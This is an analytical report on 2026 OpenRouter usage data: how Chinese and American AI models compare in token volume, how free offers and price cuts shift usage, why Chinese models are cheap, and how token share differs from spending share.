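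Agentic API keys produced about 600 trillion of OpenRouter's 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, according to EconoTimes. Token use through human and mixed keys also grew. Those keys produced the other 190 trillion tokens, about six times as many as the whole platform had processed in January.

### American companies

In July 2026, CNBC published figures from OpenRouter on how much American companies use Chinese models. Human Progress' *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies* reproduces the opening of CNBC's report. Later reports gave higher numbers for July.

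| Period | Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% |
| Twelve months before 8 February 2026 | 11% on average |
| Each week from 8 February 2026 to CNBC's report | 30% to 46% |
| First week of July 2026 | 63% |
| Mid-July 2026 | about 58% |

The first two rows together imply an average of about 16% from July 2025 to early February 2026, so American companies' use of Chinese models had been growing for months before it passed 30%.

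The passage from CNBC doesn't define "U.S. companies". Quartz (2026), summarizing the report on 7 July, names the report's source at OpenRouter as Justin Summerville, a data and analytics specialist who also co-wrote the 2025 study. That study used billing information to locate customers, so the newer figures are probably based on it too. It is unclear how OpenRouter distinguishes a company from an individual programmer.

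If the definition does depend on billing, a start-up run from Bangalore that paid through a US entity would count as an American company. All the traffic of a Californian chat app would also count as American, even if most of its users were in Brazil. A multinational that paid for its American engineers' usage from an office in Dublin would not count.

The figures for July are less reliable than those for the spring. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* calls 58% a record but reports that the share had briefly reached 63% in the first week of July. Both figures are hard to reconcile with CNBC's peak of 46%. CNBC's data may have stopped at the end of June, but then the share would have to have risen at least 17 percentage points in about a week. Alternatively, OpenRouter may have changed how it selected or counted companies.

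The 58% also equals the listed Chinese models' share of all OpenRouter tokens in the week of 13–19 July. American companies may have been using Chinese models about as much as everyone else, or someone may have presented the platform-wide share as theirs.

Fortune (2026) gives separate figures for the platform (more than 60%) and for American firms (58%), which suggests it did not confuse the two. But it also reports that Chinese models took the top five places for the first time in July, although they had already held the top six in April. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* rounds the 58% up and doesn't seem to provide an independent measurement. The range of 30% to 46% is therefore safer to use for the first half of 2026. Even its lower end is more than six times the share in early 2025.

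Because these are shares of tokens, the proportion of American companies that used a Chinese model could be far higher or far lower.

### Which applications produce the tokens

OpenRouter can credit tokens to an application if the application includes its name and web address in each request. OpenRouter then adds up the tokens of everyone who uses that application. The programmer Simon Willison included these details in his plug-in for a command-line program (Willison, 2025). He noticed that Qwen3 14B was suddenly the plug-in's leading model and guessed that a single person was responsible. A small application's figures can easily depend on one heavy user.

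OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* includes only public applications that agree to tracking. OpenClaw was the largest by a wide margin in March 2026. It is an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps, and it can run commands, browse the web and send emails. The table shows billions of tokens per day for OpenClaw and three other agents. Kilo Code and Claude Code are coding tools, and Hermes Agent is a general-purpose agent that keeps memory between sessions.

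| Application | 23 March | Early April | 26 May | 15 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 671 | 822 | 154 | 222 |
| Kilo Code | 176 | 302 | – | 1,160 |
| Claude Code | 66 | 166 | – | 1,390 |
| Hermes Agent | 13 | 64 | 629 | 2,060 |

The April figures come from Claw Times, an OpenClaw news site that cites an analysis by Digital Applied. The May figures come from *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* (Captain Jack Smith, 2026). The November column comes from a later copy of OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings*.

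In March, OpenClaw alone was large enough to affect OpenRouter's totals. In one week it processed 4.97 trillion tokens, 71% more than the week before and roughly a quarter of the platform's total of about 20 trillion. On 23 March it accounted for 59% of the tokens used by the twenty largest tracked applications. In the week of the April headlines, it still accounted for about a fifth of the platform's tokens.

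OpenClaw's dominance lasted only a few months. By 26 May, Hermes Agent was processing four times as many tokens a day as OpenClaw. By mid-November, OpenClaw accounted for less than 1% of OpenRouter's traffic, which was about 28 trillion tokens a day according to Yicai Global's figures. Chinese models kept their lead throughout, so it can't have depended on OpenClaw's users alone.

No tracked application has replaced OpenClaw at that scale. The four largest in November used 142 trillion tokens over what appears to be a month, including 53 trillion by Hermes Agent. OpenRouter processed 790 trillion in October, so the four produced less than a fifth of the traffic and Hermes Agent about 7%. The rest came from smaller applications among the more than 250,000 that OpenRouter counts, from applications that don't agree to tracking, and from companies' own software. Most of the record Chinese volumes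 in November therefore came from programs not identified in the public ranking.

Character chat, which was prominent in the 2025 study, now accounts for little of the tracked traffic. The five largest entertainment applications tripled their volume, from about 77 billion tokens a day in March to 238 billion in November, but their share of the platform fell from between 2% and 3% to less than 1%. A conversation uses far less text than an agent working through a codebase, so the smaller share probably doesn't mean that people lost interest in fictional characters.

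OpenRouter's ranking of applications doesn't show which models each one used, but Aigazine, a minor technology site, reported figures for Kilo Code. On a day when Kilo Code processed about 313 billion tokens, 222 billion of them (71%) went to GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was offering temporary free access at the time. When an application promotes one model or sets it as the default, thousands of users may go along with that choice without comparing the model with any other.

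### Which hosts run the Chinese models

Every record in the 2025 study identifies the host, so OpenRouter could calculate how much Chinese-model traffic runs on American servers and how much on Chinese ones. The study groups its results by developer, and no breakdown by host appears to be public. The number of hosts grew from more than 60 in 2025 to more than 80 by September 2026.

Some customers care where the servers are. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many people use Chinese models through paid services such as Featherless and OpenRouter to keep their data in the United States. However, OpenRouter only forwards requests, so the data stays in the country only if the host that receives them is there. Customers can restrict their requests to hosts they trust, but the published figures don't show how many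 do.

American hosting is readily available only for open-weight models. If a Chinese developer keeps a model's weights private, only that developer and the companies it authorizes can host it, so a customer who requires an American host may be unable to use the model.

### Motives and missing users

It is hard to infer from request records why users return to a model. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month they first used a model and checked how many were active later. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month. DeepSeek had no comparably stable group, but some of its users left and came back. For example, activity among those who started with DeepSeek R1 in April rose again around the third month.

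The paper suggests that these users had tried other models and concluded that DeepSeek suited their work better. That is plausible, but the records show only that they stopped using DeepSeek and later returned. The same pattern would appear if an application changed its default model, if another developer's free offer expired or if a programmer resumed a neglected project. Even when usage rises just after a price cut, the records don't include customers' reasons for choosing the model.

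The records also don't show whether a task succeeded. If a model needs three attempts where another needs one, its volume goes up, so a dissatisfied customer could look like an enthusiastic one until they leave.

Like the ranking, the records leave out everyone who uses AI outside OpenRouter. Small models are especially likely to be missing because, as Aubakirova and colleagues point out, people often run them on their own computers. The financial software company Ramp tracks what its business customers pay for. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that only 6.1% of Ramp's customers that spent money on AI in July paid for a platform that serves open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. If Ramp's customers are at all typical, most American companies that pay for AI don't appear in OpenRouter's records.

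## How usage responds to prices and free offers

A model usually stays the same when its developer changes the price, so a change in use that follows is better evidence about the effect of price than a comparison of two different models. On OpenRouter, this effect is usually hard to isolate because free offers tend to begin on the day a model is released, when curiosity would have attracted users anyway.

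### The end of Qwen3.6 Plus's free offer

The two Alibaba models near the top of the ranking in the April week were free. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus (free)* (2026) lists a price of zero for prompt and completion tokens, and the Preview version in third place was also free. At least 6.24 trillion of the 12.96 trillion tokens processed by Chinese models that week, or 48%, were therefore free. 东方财富网's *阿里千问3.6Plus大模型登顶全球模型调用排行榜首* (2026), a reprint of a Chinese news agency's report, nevertheless describes the ranking as a count of tokens that developers pay real money for.

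The same article credits the model's performance for a 711% jump in use after the finished version came out on the evening of 2 April. A price cut can't explain the jump, since the Preview was also free. The end of the free offer is a better test of how price affects use. OpenRouter lists the paid version at $0.325 per million prompt tokens and $1.95 per million completion tokens.

The free offer most likely ended in the first half of the week of 6 April, though OpenRouter's pages for the two versions don't give the date. Dinalabs (2026), a mirror of OpenRouter's site, still showed a price of zero on 6 April. All the listed Chinese models together processed only about 5.83 trillion tokens in the week of 6–12 April, so the free model can't have kept up its record pace of 1.4 trillion a day for more than four days. None of the four Chinese models that Coinlive names on the following week's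 list was a Qwen model.

The Chinese total fell by 7.13 trillion tokens that week. If use of both Qwen models had dropped to zero immediately, that would account for 88% of the fall. The true share was probably lower, because people were still using the free version on the Monday. A two-week comparison is more reliable because the Chinese total for 13–19 April contained no Qwen tokens. That total was 8.52 trillion lower than two weeks earlier, and the two Qwen models accounted for 6.24 trillion (73%) of the drop.

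Part of the rest probably came from Xiaomi, which had stopped offering MiMo-V2-Pro for free on 2 April. Coinlive's percentages imply that the model processed only about 0.6 trillion tokens in the week of 6–12 April. Its usage recovered to 1.15 trillion tokens the following week, while it was still a paid model.

The end of the free offers fits the timing of the two weeks of decline better than higher computing prices do, though National Business Daily linked the decline to those prices in a headline on 20 April. *Token低价陷阱* (张, 2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu raised their cloud prices for AI computing in March. But Chinese volume on OpenRouter rose every week that month, so the increases would have had to take several weeks to reach users.

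In April, Anthropic also stopped letting people run the agent OpenClaw on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, and some of them moved to OpenRouter, according to the news digest *Anthropic ends Claude Pro/Max for OpenClaw*. This may have contributed to the rise in the American total from 3.03 to 4.91 trillion tokens over the same two weeks.

Most of the free use seems to have disappeared from OpenRouter rather than moved to other models there. The platform's total fell by 6.4 trillion tokens in two weeks, from 27 to 20.6 trillion, which is about what the two Qwen models had processed. Many people apparently used free models for work they wouldn't pay even 33 cents per million tokens to have done.

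### How much use remains when a model stops being free

Tencent's Hy3 kept far more of its users. Tencent released it on 6 July, free for a limited time, and it ranked first that week with 6.13 trillion tokens, according to 宋 (2026) in *连续七周增长！中国大模型周调用量达27.58万亿Token，是美国的四倍以上*. Chinese models' total rose by only 4.13 trillion, so it would have fallen without Hy3.

Separate figures for the free and paid versions show how use changed.

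| Week | Hy3, free | Hy3, paid |
|---|---|---|
| 6–12 July | 6.13 trillion | – |
| 20–26 July | 1.76 trillion | 3.94 trillion |
| 27 July–2 August | – | 4.82 trillion |
| 3–9 August | – | 8.05 trillion |

Within a month of the release, people were using the paid version more than they had used the free one in its first week. The last figure comes from 华侨网's *连续15周霸榜！中国AI大模型调用量缘何跑赢美国？* (2026). OpenRouter's total volume also grew by 21% that week, so some of Hy3's 67% rise reflected a general increase.

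Tencent had already offered a preview version of Hy3 for free, and it led the ranking in early May. A version without the free label was still processing 4.14 trillion tokens a week in mid-June, according to *18.42万亿Token！中国AI大模型周调用量连续七周领跑* (宋, 2026).

DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* describes two more cases from the autumn. The column also reports that Space Bunny Alpha, the anonymous model that topped the ranking around the start of October, was MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The table compares each model's free and paid use.

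| Model | While free | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 4.6 trillion | less than 0.96 trillion | less than 21% |
| Hy3 | 6.13 trillion | 4.82 trillion | 79% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 13.70 trillion | 6.23 trillion | 45% |
| Step 5 Preview | – | – | about 30%, then 52% |

The figure for Qwen3.6 Plus is an upper limit because the model did not make the list for the week of 13–19 April, when the seventh model had 0.96 trillion tokens. DoNews writes in its summary that MiniMax kept more than half of its volume, but the figures it reports work out to 45%. StepFun's Step 5 Preview lost about 70% of its volume in one week and grew by 72% the next.

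The anonymous free models of 2026 had equally mixed results. Ox Alpha turned out to be Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash, which ranked second at the end of October. Owl Alpha was LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, and it has not returned to the top twenty since Meituan identified itself as the developer in June. A free offer brings a model many users for a few weeks, but the number who stay varies so much between models that price can't be the only thing users consider.

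American developers make free offers too. Sinolytics, a consultancy, attributes a spike of about 150% in weekly token volume to the free versions of Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. This can't be OpenRouter's total volume, which grew by 12.6% in Hy3's first free week. Nemotron's volume rose by 109% that week, which put it on the list for the first time.

### Price cuts by Xiaomi and OpenAI

Xiaomi cut the price of MiMo-V2.5-Pro in the spring, and the model's weekly volume rose by 321%. 宋 reports that it ranked eighth in the last week of May and then dropped off the list. 龙 reports in *华尔街激辩“Token经济学”* that a Goldman Sachs trader put the price cut at nearly 99%. It is unclear whether a cut that large applied to every kind of token or only to the cheapest, such as cached prompts.

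If the price of every token had fallen by 99%, Xiaomi would have earned only about 4% as much from the model as before, even with 4.21 times the tokens. To keep its revenue from falling, it could have cut the average price by at most 76%.

The extra use may have continued even though MiMo-V2.5-Pro dropped off the list in the first week of June. Claude Opus 4.8 also missed the list that week with about 1.16 trillion tokens, so MiMo-V2.5-Pro may still have had more than a trillion. Use of its sister model, MiMo-V2.5, grew by 50% that week, to 2.19 trillion tokens, and some customers may have switched from one Xiaomi model to the other.

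The clearest American case was GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest and fastest of three new OpenAI models. OpenAI released it on 10 July and, less than three weeks later, cut its price by 80%. In the week of 27 July to 2 August, Luna's volume rose by 456% to 1.95 trillion tokens, according to 宋, so it must have been about 0.35 trillion the week before.

A 456% rise means customers used 5.56 times as many tokens. At a fifth of the price, they would have spent 5.56 × 0.2 = 1.11 times as much as before, so OpenAI's revenue from Luna on OpenRouter would have grown by only about 11%. This assumes that the mix of prompt, cached and completion tokens stayed the same.

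That calculation probably understates the response. In *There's not enough AI*, the venture investor Tunguz dates the divergence between the prices of Luna and its more expensive sibling Sol to Thursday, 30 July. If use stayed at its old level until then, Luna's daily tokens from Thursday to Sunday were about nine times that level, and daily spending rose by about 80%.

The following week supports the higher estimate. Luna ranked fifth, behind a model with 5.39 trillion tokens. If the list had its usual nine models, the bottom five averaged about 3 trillion, so Luna, the largest of them, had at least that many. Its volume was therefore about 9 to 15 times its level before the cut, and spending on it was 1.7 to 3.1 times as high. But Luna was less than a month old at the time and might have grown without the cut.

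In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at half the older Luna's promotional price, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨146万亿创新高，“太空兔”领衔4款新模型入榜* (2026). The new model processed 2.86 trillion tokens in its first week and ranked fourth by 1 November, the only American model in the top five. OpenRouter users evidently turn to cheap American models as readily as to cheap Chinese ones when the models are good enough.

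### Estimates of price sensitivity

Economists measure the response to a price by its elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. For a large change from price *p*₀ to *p*₁ and volume *q*₀ to *q*₁, the elasticity is −ln(*q*₁/*q*₀) / ln(*p*₁/*p*₀). Luna's first week gives ln 5.56 / ln 5, or 1.07. After a price cut, spending stays the same if the elasticity is 1 and rises if it is higher.

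Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter in 2025 and found almost no relation between price and use. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. By that estimate, OpenAI's 80% price cut should have raised Luna's volume by 8% to 12%, but volume rose 456%.

These results are compatible because the estimate compares models that differ in much more than price, so it mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality. Suppose one model costs $5 per million tokens and another costs 50 cents. The expensive model solves harder problems, so people use it nearly as much as the cheap one, and price appears to hardly matter in the comparison. If its developer then cuts the price to $1 without making the model worse, it becomes much cheaper than others of similar quality and can take a lot of their usage.

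A model with a small share of traffic can also multiply its volume while the overall market barely changes. In the week of its price cut, Luna's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 0.6% to 3.4%, while the platform's total fell by 2%. Only a small part of all traffic had to move for Luna to grow more than fivefold. If every developer had cut prices by 80%, no model would have become cheaper relative to its rivals, and each would probably have grown far less.

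Fradkin's study helps explain why traffic can move so fast. Many of the apps in the data used several models at once, which economists call multihoming. An app that already works with four models can send more of its requests to the cheapest one with little new programming. Fradkin also found that new models gain users quickly and then level off within weeks, so much of the growth in a model's first weeks may have nothing to do with a free offer or a price cut.

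In Fradkin's data, some model releases mainly took use away from existing models, while others mainly brought in new demand. DeepSeek's October release did some of both. V4.1 Flash 1017 grew by 43% in the last week of October, but all V4.1 releases together grew by only 22%, from 51.6 to 63 trillion tokens. According to DoNews, DeepSeek kept the same access point for the new release, so developers didn't have to change their code. Some may therefore have moved to it without choosing to.

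A later paper by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimates short-run elasticities just above 1, close to the figure from Luna's first week. At that elasticity, falling prices alone would raise spending only slightly, although cheaper tokens are often said to lead to higher bills. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023 while spending on language models has grown. It cites an economist who compares this with the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that Britain burned more coal once steam engines needed less of it. Better models and the spread of agents probably account for more of the growth than lower prices do.

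OpenRouter's customers may also respond to prices more strongly than others do. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us* (2026) finds that developers and large companies behave differently. 董's *72%的Token消耗却仅占27%的支出* reports that developers keep moving to cheaper models, while companies are using more of the expensive ones. The average price API customers actually paid fell by 39% in the second half of 2025, and by 44% on OpenRouter. It then fell by only 6% from January to May 2026.

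An index from the data company Silicon Data differs even in direction. It tracks the average price paid per million tokens across the market, and it more than doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, then fell on 11 of the 12 days to 11 June, as 龙 reports. Averages like these depend heavily on which customers and models they include. If customers who buy 100 units at $10 each add another 100 at $1, the average drops to $5.50 even though no price has changed and spending has risen.

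### How much cheaper Chinese models are

The size of the price gap depends on which models are compared. Sinolytics compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million completion tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8, which costs $25, or about 89 times as much. 华侨网 gives 18 cents for Chinese models and $4 for American ones, but 18 cents is the lowest Chinese price. Summerville, OpenRouter's analyst, says that open Chinese models can cost 60% to 90% less than leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

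Codesota calculated an average price for each developer in April, weighted by how much people used each of its models.

| Developer | Country | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | $7.78 |
| OpenAI | US | $5.23 |
| Z.ai | China | $1.88 |
| Xiaomi | China | $1.45 |
| Google | US | $1.16 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | $0.77 |
| xAI | US | $0.69 |
| MiniMax | China | $0.42 |
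| DeepSeek | China | $0.31 |
| StepFun | China | $0.16 |

These prices average about $0.89 for the six Chinese developers and $4.45 for the American ones (including Nvidia) when weighted by each developer's tokens. Chinese models were about 80% cheaper, within Summerville's range. But most of the gap comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google charged less than Z.ai or Xiaomi, and xAI charged less than Alibaba.

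### Why they are cheap

The best-documented reason is that many Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a few parts of the model process each token. Tencent's Hy3 has 295 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion of them for any one token, so it needs roughly as much arithmetic per token as a 21-billion-parameter model. The host still has to keep all 295 billion parameters in memory.

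Chinese models typically use up to about 10% of their parameters at a time and American ones 15% to 30%, according to 华侨网, which draws on the Financial Times' Chinese edition. The American range is hard to check because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models. The percentage matters less than the number of parameters in use. A model that uses 5% of a trillion parameters (50 billion) needs more computation per token than one that uses 20% of 100 billion (20 billion).

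Caching lowers the cost further, especially for agents. 刘 (2026) reports in *AI调用量连续20周超美国，中国大模型靠什么抢市场？* that about 90% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's early traffic was cached tokens. OpenRouter put the resulting cost at about $0.006 per million tokens, some 80% below similar models such as GLM 5.3 Flash. American companies also offer caching, so it gives Chinese models an advantage only if their discount is larger or their cache works better.

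华侨网 also mentions China's electricity supply and data center construction, but gives no figures for either. Cheap Chinese power could lower the cost of running Qwen3.6 Plus if Alibaba's international cloud, the model's only host on OpenRouter, runs it on servers in China. It can't lower the cost of running an open-weight model on servers in Virginia.

Low training costs explain less about the low prices of Chinese models than they might seem to. 华侨网 cites estimates that some Chinese models cost a tenth as much to train as American ones. Training is a one-time expense that doesn't change the cost of processing another million tokens. A developer has to recover that expense eventually, but independent hosts of an open-weight model don't.

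Meanwhile, the rent for Nvidia's H200 chips rose by 160% between January and September 2026, and the rent for the older H100 rose by 35%, according to 董, who cites Goldman Sachs. If rents rise while token prices fall, hosts must either be getting more tokens out of each chip or earning less on each token. The research group Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, so greater efficiency could explain much of the gap between rents and token prices. That trend also covers American models, so it doesn't by itself explain why Chinese ones are cheaper.

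Competition has played a part in the price cuts. DeepSeek lowered its prices by 75% around the time of Xiaomi's cut, and the Goldman trader whom 龙 quotes described a price war. The trader's explanation, that shortages of computing capacity were easing, fits poorly with the later rise in chip rents. A simpler explanation is that customers can switch between similar models within hours, as they did when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

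Chinese developers charge more where they face less competition. According to 张, Z.ai charges 24 to 28 yuan per million completion tokens for GLM-5.1, which it recommends for programming and agents, and 8 to 16 yuan for the older GLM-4.7. 张 argues that developers charge little for simple tasks to win customers and profit from harder ones.

Free offers are the most extreme form of this strategy, and the developer can get something in return. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus Preview* warns that the model collects prompts and replies, which can be used to improve it. Alibaba also got a record and a week of headlines. At the paid version's prices, including the usual savings from caching, the 4.6 trillion tokens that the free Qwen3.6 Plus processed in the April week would have cost users roughly $1 million, a modest advertising budget for a company of Alibaba's size.

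Subsidies are a less convincing explanation for prices that stay low for months. A developer may accept losses to gain customers or data, but an independent host that runs someone else's open-weight model has much less reason to sell below cost. If several such hosts offer a model at a similarly low price, it is probably cheap to run.

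## Spending and revenue on OpenRouter

Chinese models lead OpenRouter's ranking by tokens, but American models lead by the money customers spend. Free use adds tokens but no spending.

### Share of spend by task

OpenRouter ranks the leading models in each task by their share of spending, which leaves out free use. In one week of October, the free versions of MiniMax M3.1 Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra accounted for about 15% of the tokens processed by the ten most-used models, according to OpenRouter.

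According to 刘, software accounted for 40.2% of all spending in the week of 16–22 November, data processing for 20.8% and information tasks for 14.7%. Writing, assistance and creative work each accounted for between 6% and 7%. The software category includes implementation (writing the code itself), which accounted for 16.2% of all spending. The table gives the published shares for four of its ten leading models.

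| Rank by spending on implementation | Model | Developer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 22% |
| 2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 10.1% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google (US) | 6.4% |
| 6 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek (China) | 5.2% |

Four of the top ten models by spending on implementation were Chinese. A week later only three were, although Chinese models' token use had risen by almost half that week. By contrast, seven of the top ten models by tokens were Chinese, as 刘 notes.

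In the earlier week, the four Chinese models among the ten leaders accounted for less spending than the other six. Two of the four are missing from the table, but they ranked below Gemini, so each had at most 6.4%. The four Chinese models therefore had at most 28.1% combined, while Opus and Gemini alone had 28.4%.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed about nine times as many tokens as Opus 5.5 that week across all tasks. But customers spent more than four times as much on Opus as on DeepSeek for implementation tasks.

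In October, OpenRouter still used older task categories. General tasks accounted for 32.1% of spending, agent tasks for 30.9% and code for 26.7%, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek调用量连续三周全球第一，但最赚钱的还是海外模型*. Because the categories changed, code's 26.7% can't be compared with software's 40.2% a month later.

One of the general tasks was classification, such as labeling documents or sorting customers' complaints. Opus 5.5 led this task with 10.3% of spending, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the only Chinese model among the leaders. 刘 concludes that developers spend most on top foreign models when a task demands accuracy. That may be true, but Opus costs so much more per token that it could lead in spending even if most developers used cheaper models.

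### Estimates by developer and host

OpenRouter does not publish a breakdown of total spending by developer or country. Its Data API provides token volumes, each task's share of requests and tokens, and the cost of coding sessions. The company's chart of developers shows each developer's share of requests. DeepSeek had 26.5% and Anthropic 5.5% in the week of 19 October.

Outsiders have estimated spending by multiplying tokens by prices. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) concluded in April that premium models received most of the spending because they cost 10 to 30 times as much. The website *Who's winning the AI race?* estimates each developer's weekly revenue, assuming that 98.5% of tokens are prompt tokens. Its stated method doesn't include the discount for cached prompts, and including it can change the estimate by a factor of several.

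Vantage, a company that tracks cloud costs, estimates billings by host in *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026). It puts OpenAI's billings on 27 November at $6.66 million for 1.67 trillion tokens, or about $4 per million tokens. This estimate looks too high. The inexpensive GPT-6.1 Luna averaged 1.06 trillion tokens a day that week. If OpenAI hosted all of those tokens and they brought in little revenue, its other models would have had to average nearly $11 per million tokens.

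An earlier estimate in Vantage's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows how such figures can be wrong. It uses an average price of $9 per million tokens on Anthropic's own servers. The list prices were $5 for prompts and $25 for completions, so completions would have to make up a fifth of the tokens to give that average. On OpenRouter, they made up closer to a fiftieth of the tokens for a Claude model.

### Hy4 flash and Claude Opus 5.5 compared

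A model's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of revenue. According to 宋, Tencent's Hy4 flash processed 26.6 trillion tokens in the week of 23–29 November, at list prices of 0.5 yuan per million prompt tokens and 2 yuan per million completion tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 processed 6.55 trillion, and 宋 reported in October that it costs $4 per million prompt tokens and $20 per million completion tokens.

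The prompt share comes from OpenRouter's page for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, which listed 9.17 billion prompt tokens and 165 million completion tokens in a day. Prompts therefore made up 98.2% of the total. With that share for both models and an exchange rate of 7 yuan to the dollar, weekly revenue at list prices works out as follows:

- **Hy4 flash:** 26.12 trillion prompt tokens bring in 13.1 million yuan and 0.48 trillion completion tokens bring in 1.0 million, for a total of 14.0 million yuan, or $2.0 million.
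- **Claude Opus 5.5:** 6.43 trillion prompt tokens bring in $25.7 million and 0.12 trillion completion tokens bring in $2.4 million, for a total of $28.1 million.

Opus would thus earn 14 times as much from a quarter of the tokens. The prompt share hardly affects this ratio, which would be 14.6 if the share were 93%, roughly what it was in Fradkin's data from early 2025.

Caching greatly lowers both totals. Cached prompt tokens cost 0.02 yuan per million for Hy4 flash and $0.20 per million for Opus 5.5, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs. The share of prompt tokens that are cached has to be estimated for these two models from related models. OpenRouter's *Tencent: Hy4 preview* gives 95% for that model's main host, where customers paid an average of 8 cents per million prompt tokens instead of the listed 83 cents. OpenRouter's *Claude Opus 5* gives 82% to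 86% for the three main hosts and an average of about 83% across all standard hosts.

| Assumption about prompts | Hy4 flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $2.0 million | $28.1 million | 14 |
| 83% cached for both models | $0.52 million | $7.8 million | 15 |
| 95% cached for Hy4 flash, 83% for Opus | $0.30 million | $7.8 million | 26 |

The rate in the last row is the most realistic. At that rate, Hy4 flash would need to process about 690 trillion tokens a week to earn as much as Opus. That is nearly three times what all of OpenRouter processed.

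These figures leave out Anthropic's extra charge for storing a prompt in the cache, which raised the average prompt price of Opus 5 by about 8%. They also assume that OpenRouter includes cached tokens in its count for Claude. If it doesn't, the 6.55 trillion tokens were mostly billed at full price, and Opus earned at least $28 million.

### OpenRouter's own revenue

OpenRouter charges a percentage fee, so it earns much more from expensive models. In the most realistic case above, a 5.5% fee would bring in about $430,000 a week from Opus 5.5 and $17,000 from Hy4 flash.

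In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026), the outside research firm Sacra estimates OpenRouter's total revenue at an annual rate of $140 million in July 2026, after four months of growth at 29% a month. If all of it came from a 5% to 5.5% fee on customer spending, that spending was about $2.5 to $2.8 billion a year. Stripe's purchase price of more than $7 billion was at least 50 times OpenRouter's estimated annual revenue.

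Asplund also estimates that revenue per token fell by about 60% as cheap Chinese models grew. This explanation makes sense, because a fixed percentage of a lower price is a smaller fee. But the estimate is inconsistent with the estimate of 29% monthly revenue growth if both cover the same months. Four months of that growth would multiply revenue by 2.8, so with 60% less revenue per token, the number of tokens would have to have grown sevenfold.

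According to Asplund, OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled from March. National Business Daily's totals show similar growth, from about 20 trillion tokens a week in late March to 60 trillion in July. If so, revenue per token fell by only about 8%. The 60% figure may cover a longer period, since YipitData found that the average price paid on OpenRouter had already dropped by 44% in the second half of 2025.

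The shift to Chinese models probably couldn't have caused a 60% fall in the average price by itself. In April, average prices were about $0.89 per million tokens for Chinese developers and $4.45 for American ones. Even if Chinese models' share of tokens had risen from zero to half at those prices, the overall average would have fallen by only 40%. Cheaper American models and more caching would have had to account for the rest.

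### What the $4,811 workload was

In a frequently repeated comparison, one complete run through a standard set of tests for AI models costs $4,811 with Claude, $3,357 with ChatGPT and $544 with GLM. PixelMind AI (2026), a technology news site, attributes the Claude figure to CNBC in May 2026, along with $1,071 for DeepSeek and $948 for Kimi. These figures are not the cost of a company's monthly use or a typical programming job.

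The tests were most likely the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models and publishes what it costs to run them. In a later round of that index, the average cost per task was $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, $2.03 for Claude Opus 5 and $1.54 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

In the May comparison, Claude cost 4.5 times as much as DeepSeek and almost nine times as much as GLM. These differences are far smaller than the 89-fold gap between the completion prices of Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The cost of a test run includes prompts, completions and different amounts of reasoning, so it is closer than a per-token price to what a customer pays for finished work. The ratio could be quite different for customers who rarely set problems like those in the tests.

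Victor Su-Ortiz, who works in marketing at MiniMax, told Michigan Public that everything comes down to the cost per token. PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of completing a task. PitchBook is right on this point, because a model with a tenth of the price per token saves nothing if it needs ten times as many tokens.

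OpenRouter's chart of coding-agent session costs comes closer to what customers need to know. It covers only paid use and groups sessions by length, but two sessions of the same length can produce very different amounts of working code.

### Spending as a measure of value

OpenRouter customers can switch from Opus 5.5 to Hy4 flash, whose average price per token is about a hundredth of Opus's, by changing the model's name in their requests. Those who keep paying for Opus presumably think it does their work better, although some may never have tried anything else.

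Price alone doesn't determine how much customers use a model or spend on it. Fable 5 cost more per task than Opus 5, but no Fable model was among the top three by spending for implementation in mid-November, when a Chinese model came second. Qwen 2 7B cost about 5 cents per million tokens but attracted little use, according to Aubakirova and colleagues.

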